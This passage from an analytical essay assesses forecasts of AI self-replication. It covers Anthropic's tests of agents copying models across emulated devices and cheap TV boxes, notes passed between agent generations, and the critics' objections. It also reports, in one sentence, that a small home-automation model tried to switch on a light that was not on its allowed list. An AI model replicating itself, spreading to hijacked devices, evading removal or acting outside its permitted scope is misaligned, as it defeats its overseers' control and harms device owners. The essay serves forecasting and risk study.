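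It is also hard to say how long survival is as a task. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because the work splits into independent pieces. An agent that does the equivalent of five minutes of human work a day to keep a server alive does about 30 hours of work in a year. The relevant length may be five minutes if each day's work is independent, but it is closer to 30 hours if early decisions constrain later ones. Neither figure accounts for the risk that the host closes the account, which depends on calendar time and on what the host knows, because a time horizon measures only human working time.

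Defenders can also make the task longer. Suppose their measures double $L$ every $G$ months. The agent's horizon then gains on the task more slowly, and the wait becomes

$$\text{wait}=\frac{\log_2(L/H)}{1/D-1/G}$$

If the agents' time horizon doubles every 3.6 months ($D$) and defenders double the length of the task every 12 months ($G$), the wait for a task that now takes 160 hours rises from about seven months to ten. If defenders doubled the length every four months, the wait would be six years, and if they matched the agents' pace, the horizon would never catch up. No benchmark measures $G$, and over short periods the task may well not get longer at all, because most hosting companies have had no replicating agents to respond to.

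## Published replication forecasts and how to score them

Anthropic staff have made two dated forecasts about AI replication. In April 2024, chief executive Dario Amodei said that models close to surviving in the wild could arrive between 2025 and 2028. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman of the Frontier Red Team predicted that small models would match a much larger one on a simplified replication test by the end of that year.

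### What Anthropic tested

Zhou and Freeman were interested in models with 30 billion parameters or fewer, because these might run on cheap household electronics that nobody can switch off centrally. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that they split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each and have 4 gigabytes of memory. The model produced 0.39 tokens per second. At that speed, the boxes would need about 31 hours to write the roughly 43,000 tokens that GLM-5.2 writes per task on the general-ability index described in Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026).

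A large population would only partly make up for this. According to 华尔街见闻, the researchers calculated that a network of two million hijacked devices could run about 133,000 copies of such a model, which together would match the output of about 40 high-end data-centre processors. The researchers divided up and installed the model themselves, so the experiment with TV boxes tested the hardware and not an agent's skill.

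The agents were tested on a firewalled network of eight cloud machines set up to behave like Android devices. Each agent started on one machine, with instructions to find the others, copy itself to them and get a model running on each. The smaller models couldn't carry out the full sequence of steps. GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model that did, reaching all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other.

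Five trials are too few to estimate GLM-5.2's success rate on this network precisely. Four successes in five give a 95% Wilson interval of 38% to 96%.

### What the forecast extrapolates

Zhou and Freeman predict that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their "historical rate". They also predict that small replicators that carry their own weights "may be possible soon after", but give no date. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) notes that the researchers call the end-of-2026 date a rough estimate.

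According to Nolan, the estimate is based on how quickly small, freely available models have improved. That improvement must have been measured by a proxy, such as success at the separate steps or a measure of general ability, because no small model had any end-to-end success on the eight machines from which to calculate a trend.

The choice of proxy could matter a lot. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, call it a mistake to measure all past models on a single set of benchmarks, because every benchmark is a product of its era. GLM-5.2, for example, beat its predecessor by only three points on GPQA Diamond, reaching 89%, but by 16 points on CritPt, a much harder science test, reaching 21%. A small model might catch up with GLM-5.2 on GPQA Diamond long before it does on CritPt.

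An error in the pace would affect the forecast less. GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, came out on 13 June 2026 (Lambert, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*). The forecast implies that a model about 25 times smaller can catch up in six and a half months. Zhou and Freeman published it with 80 days left in the year, so if small models closed the remaining gap at half the expected speed, the date would slip only to late March 2027.

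The forecast explicitly assumes premise 1, that scores will keep rising. It avoids multiplying stage success rates because it compares other models with one that already completes the whole process. But it still depends on a form of premise 2, because a small model with the same proxy score as GLM-5.2 would also have to be as good at putting the steps together, which is where small models fail. The prediction about small replicators also needs premises 3 and 4, since the agent in the test didn't have to get past a login or run its own directing model on the devices it reached.

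By one measure, small models had already succeeded. In the Palisade experiment, published five months before the forecast, Qwen3.6-27B copied its own weights. The model is under the 30-billion-parameter limit, though it had data-centre processors and a second agent to help. Two laboratory tests of nominally the same ability can therefore give dates more than half a year apart.

The deadline for matching GLM-5.2 is 31 December 2026, so nobody can score that prediction yet. A home experiment from late October suggests how much hardware would constrain small replicators. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) ran a 1-billion-parameter model on a single-board computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. The model wrote about 13 tokens per second, a useful speed, and passed six of eight simple checks. It also tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on its list of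 devices. The 4-billion-parameter version needed about 3.6 gigabytes, but the board had only 3 gigabytes free. An agent with 9 billion parameters would have to run across several such devices or find better ones.

### Notes for later copies

In another experiment, Zhou and Freeman used Qwen3.5-9B, without retraining it, to run agents that tried to get a model working on unfamiliar hardware. When an agent failed or got stuck, the scaffold started a fresh one and gave it the old one's notes, including the error messages it had read and the approaches it had tried. 华尔街见闻 reports that the first of six generations succeeded 45% of the time and later ones between 61% and 84%.

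The 84% is the best of five later generations, so luck may have contributed to it. Even the lowest figure is a useful gain, though. On the log-odds curve used earlier for RepliBench, going from 45% to 61% takes about five months of progress in models, and going from 45% to 84% takes about 13. (Three independent attempts at 45% would also give an 83% chance of at least one success. The notes deserve the credit only if each rate counts that generation's own attempts, as the report's wording suggests.)

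A stage's success rate can change from one generation of copies to the next, which complicates premise 2. In Palisade's chain of copies, the rate fell, perhaps because each agent inherited an untidy installation, but it rose when the agents had notes. What a copy inherits may matter as much as which model it runs. A forecast that uses one success rate for every generation could therefore be too high or too low.

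Giving Qwen3.5-9B access to Claude Opus 4.8 as an adviser didn't improve its results, though some other kinds of help did. When the small model was badly stuck, it couldn't produce useful questions for the adviser.

### The critics

Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, argued that the researchers had designed their test to succeed and that it still "failed to demonstrate the headline". Nolan quotes him as objecting that the testers' own software launched the agents, the agents had explicit instructions to spread, and the target machines required no login.

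The objection to the instructions matters little for a forecast of ability, because testing whether a model can do something requires getting it to try, and the simplest way is to tell it to. Someone has to start the first agent in any test, so the launcher is a problem only if it also started the later copies.

Open access is more serious because it removes a stage. Zhou and Freeman accept this and call their result an upper bound on real-world success. However, ordinary malware clearly does pass this stage on many cheap devices. At its peak, the Kimwolf network contained more than two million hijacked devices, mostly TV boxes and cheap routers. The experiment doesn't measure how often these agents would pass the stage. The result is also not an upper bound in every respect, because it covers one scaffold and the notes show how much a change of scaffold can add.

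According to The Dispute Index, Kurtzer also said that the experiments showed no self-replication at all, and that is correct by the Fudan definition. GLM-5.2 was too big for the emulated devices, so it directed the copying from a separate server and installed an 8-billion-parameter model on each device. Switching off that server would have stopped the spread. The small models already installed would have kept running, but small models couldn't complete the process. Zhou and Freeman don't claim otherwise, and Saxton quotes them as saying "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

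The critics therefore have a stronger case against the headlines than against the forecast itself. The forecast is only that small models will match GLM-5.2 on this test, which could easily happen without putting anyone's home devices at risk.

### Amodei's 2024 forecast

Amodei made his forecast in *What if Dario Amodei Is Right About A.I.?*, an April 2024 interview on The Ezra Klein Show. Anthropic was using a scale of AI safety levels modelled on the biosafety levels of virology laboratories, and Amodei put the models of the time at level 2. At level 4, models would be "pretty close to being able to replicate and survive in the wild" on various measures. Amodei thought this level could arrive anywhere from 2025 to 2028.

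News coverage soon repeated the forecast without its qualifications. The headline of This Week Health's *Anthropic CEO Says That by Next Year, AI Models Could Be Able*, which summarizes a Futurism report, keeps the earliest year and omits "pretty close".

How well the forecast has done depends on the end point.

| End point | Closest result so far | Score for 2025–2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Local copy | The Fudan team dates this ability to June 2024 | Happened before the period began |
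| Installed copy | Qwen models installed their own weights on weak targets in 2026 | Happened within the period |
| Chain | Qwen3.6-27B made three copies in a 2026 demonstration | Happened within the period |
| Self-sustaining population | Laboratory growth only, with nobody removing copies | Still open |

"Survive in the wild" describes only the last of these, so it seems fairest to leave the forecast open for its remaining two years. But "pretty close" makes the forecast easier to meet, and it is unclear by how much. In April 2025, AISI found that five leading models posed no credible threat of self-replication, although they succeeded at many of the components and were improving rapidly. A generous judge could call that pretty close and mark the forecast correct in its first year, while a strict one would wait for a population that survives.

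Judges have already disagreed in this way about an actual experiment. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* discusses an early system that copied its weights and scaffold, adapting to errors along the way. The essay says the system plausibly crossed a red line for self-replication but fell short of METR's threshold for autonomous replication.

Amodei's use of "could" makes his forecast even harder to fault. If 2028 ends without a surviving population, his claim that one could have arrived won't strictly have been wrong.

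### The general record

Most AI forecasts of the last two years underestimated progress, at least on benchmarks. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of forecasting geopolitical questions) and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

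Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. In August 2025 or soon after, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate of when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

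Todd blames the slow forecasts on two mistakes. Forecasters expected that progress might return to its slower pace from before 2024, and they underrated small gains at the bottom of the scale. When progress is steady on a logarithmic curve, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as 10% to 20%. The second mistake is also easy to make with replication tests, where people can overlook a rise from 6% to 16% because the model still mostly fails.

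This record may justify earlier forecast dates for installing a copy, but not necessarily for every part of replication. Installing a copy resembles the work that developers already train models to do and that benchmarks already measure. For instance, GLM-5.2 scored 16 points higher than its predecessor on TerminalBench, which tests command-line jobs.

The correction is much more doubtful for a self-sustaining population. Defenders can respond to replicating models by making survival harder, whereas FrontierMath problems stay the same when models start solving them. Developers also have strong commercial reasons to make models better at mathematics and coding, but none to make them better at surviving removal. And the people who underestimated benchmark scores did not also underestimate AI's effects on the wider world. Todd, like most forecasters, correctly expected no large effects on economic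 output or employment by now.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a very different impression of the record. By September 2026 it had settled five predictions, and only one had come true, a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The other four were too early. They included radiologists becoming obsolete, AI agents joining the workforce in 2025 and Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code. Five cases prove very little, especially since the site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions it can find. But they fit the same pattern, since the forecasters did better on a defined test than on changes that depended on what other people did.

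### Writing a forecast that someone can score

A replication forecast needs a fixed end point, environment, number of runs, success rate and date. Zhou and Freeman come fairly close. They specify an eight-machine network and a date, the end of 2026, but don't define precisely how well a small model has to do to "match" GLM-5.2.

If the standard is GLM-5.2's own result, at least four successes in five trials, a model with a true success rate of 80% would miss it about 26% of the time, and one with a true rate of 50% would meet it about 19% of the time. Requiring at least 14 successes in 20 trials cuts those errors to about 9% and 6%. A scorable version of the forecast might read: by 31 December 2026, a developer will have released an open-weight model with at most 30 billion parameters that gets a working model onto all eight machines in at least 14 of 20 trials, using the October scaffold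 and no notes from earlier runs.

A forecast has to specify the scaffold, because otherwise a better scaffold could make it come true without any progress in small models. It also has to say whether its date is for when a capable model exists or for when someone demonstrates the ability. These dates can be far apart: Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025, but Palisade published its replication results a year later. Someone also has to agree to run the test, or a missing result will look like a failed prediction.

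It also helps to state a probability, because a forecast that something "may be possible soon after" can't be scored without one. The Brier score, a standard measure, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

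Evaluators can't responsibly run 20 trials of a population surviving on the open internet, so a forecast of that end point has to rely on observation. For example, it could be a forecast that investigators will confirm a population of agents that pays its own costs and lasts 90 days after defenders begin removing it. The better the agents are at hiding, the longer investigators will take to confirm this, and a correct forecast will look wrong until they do.
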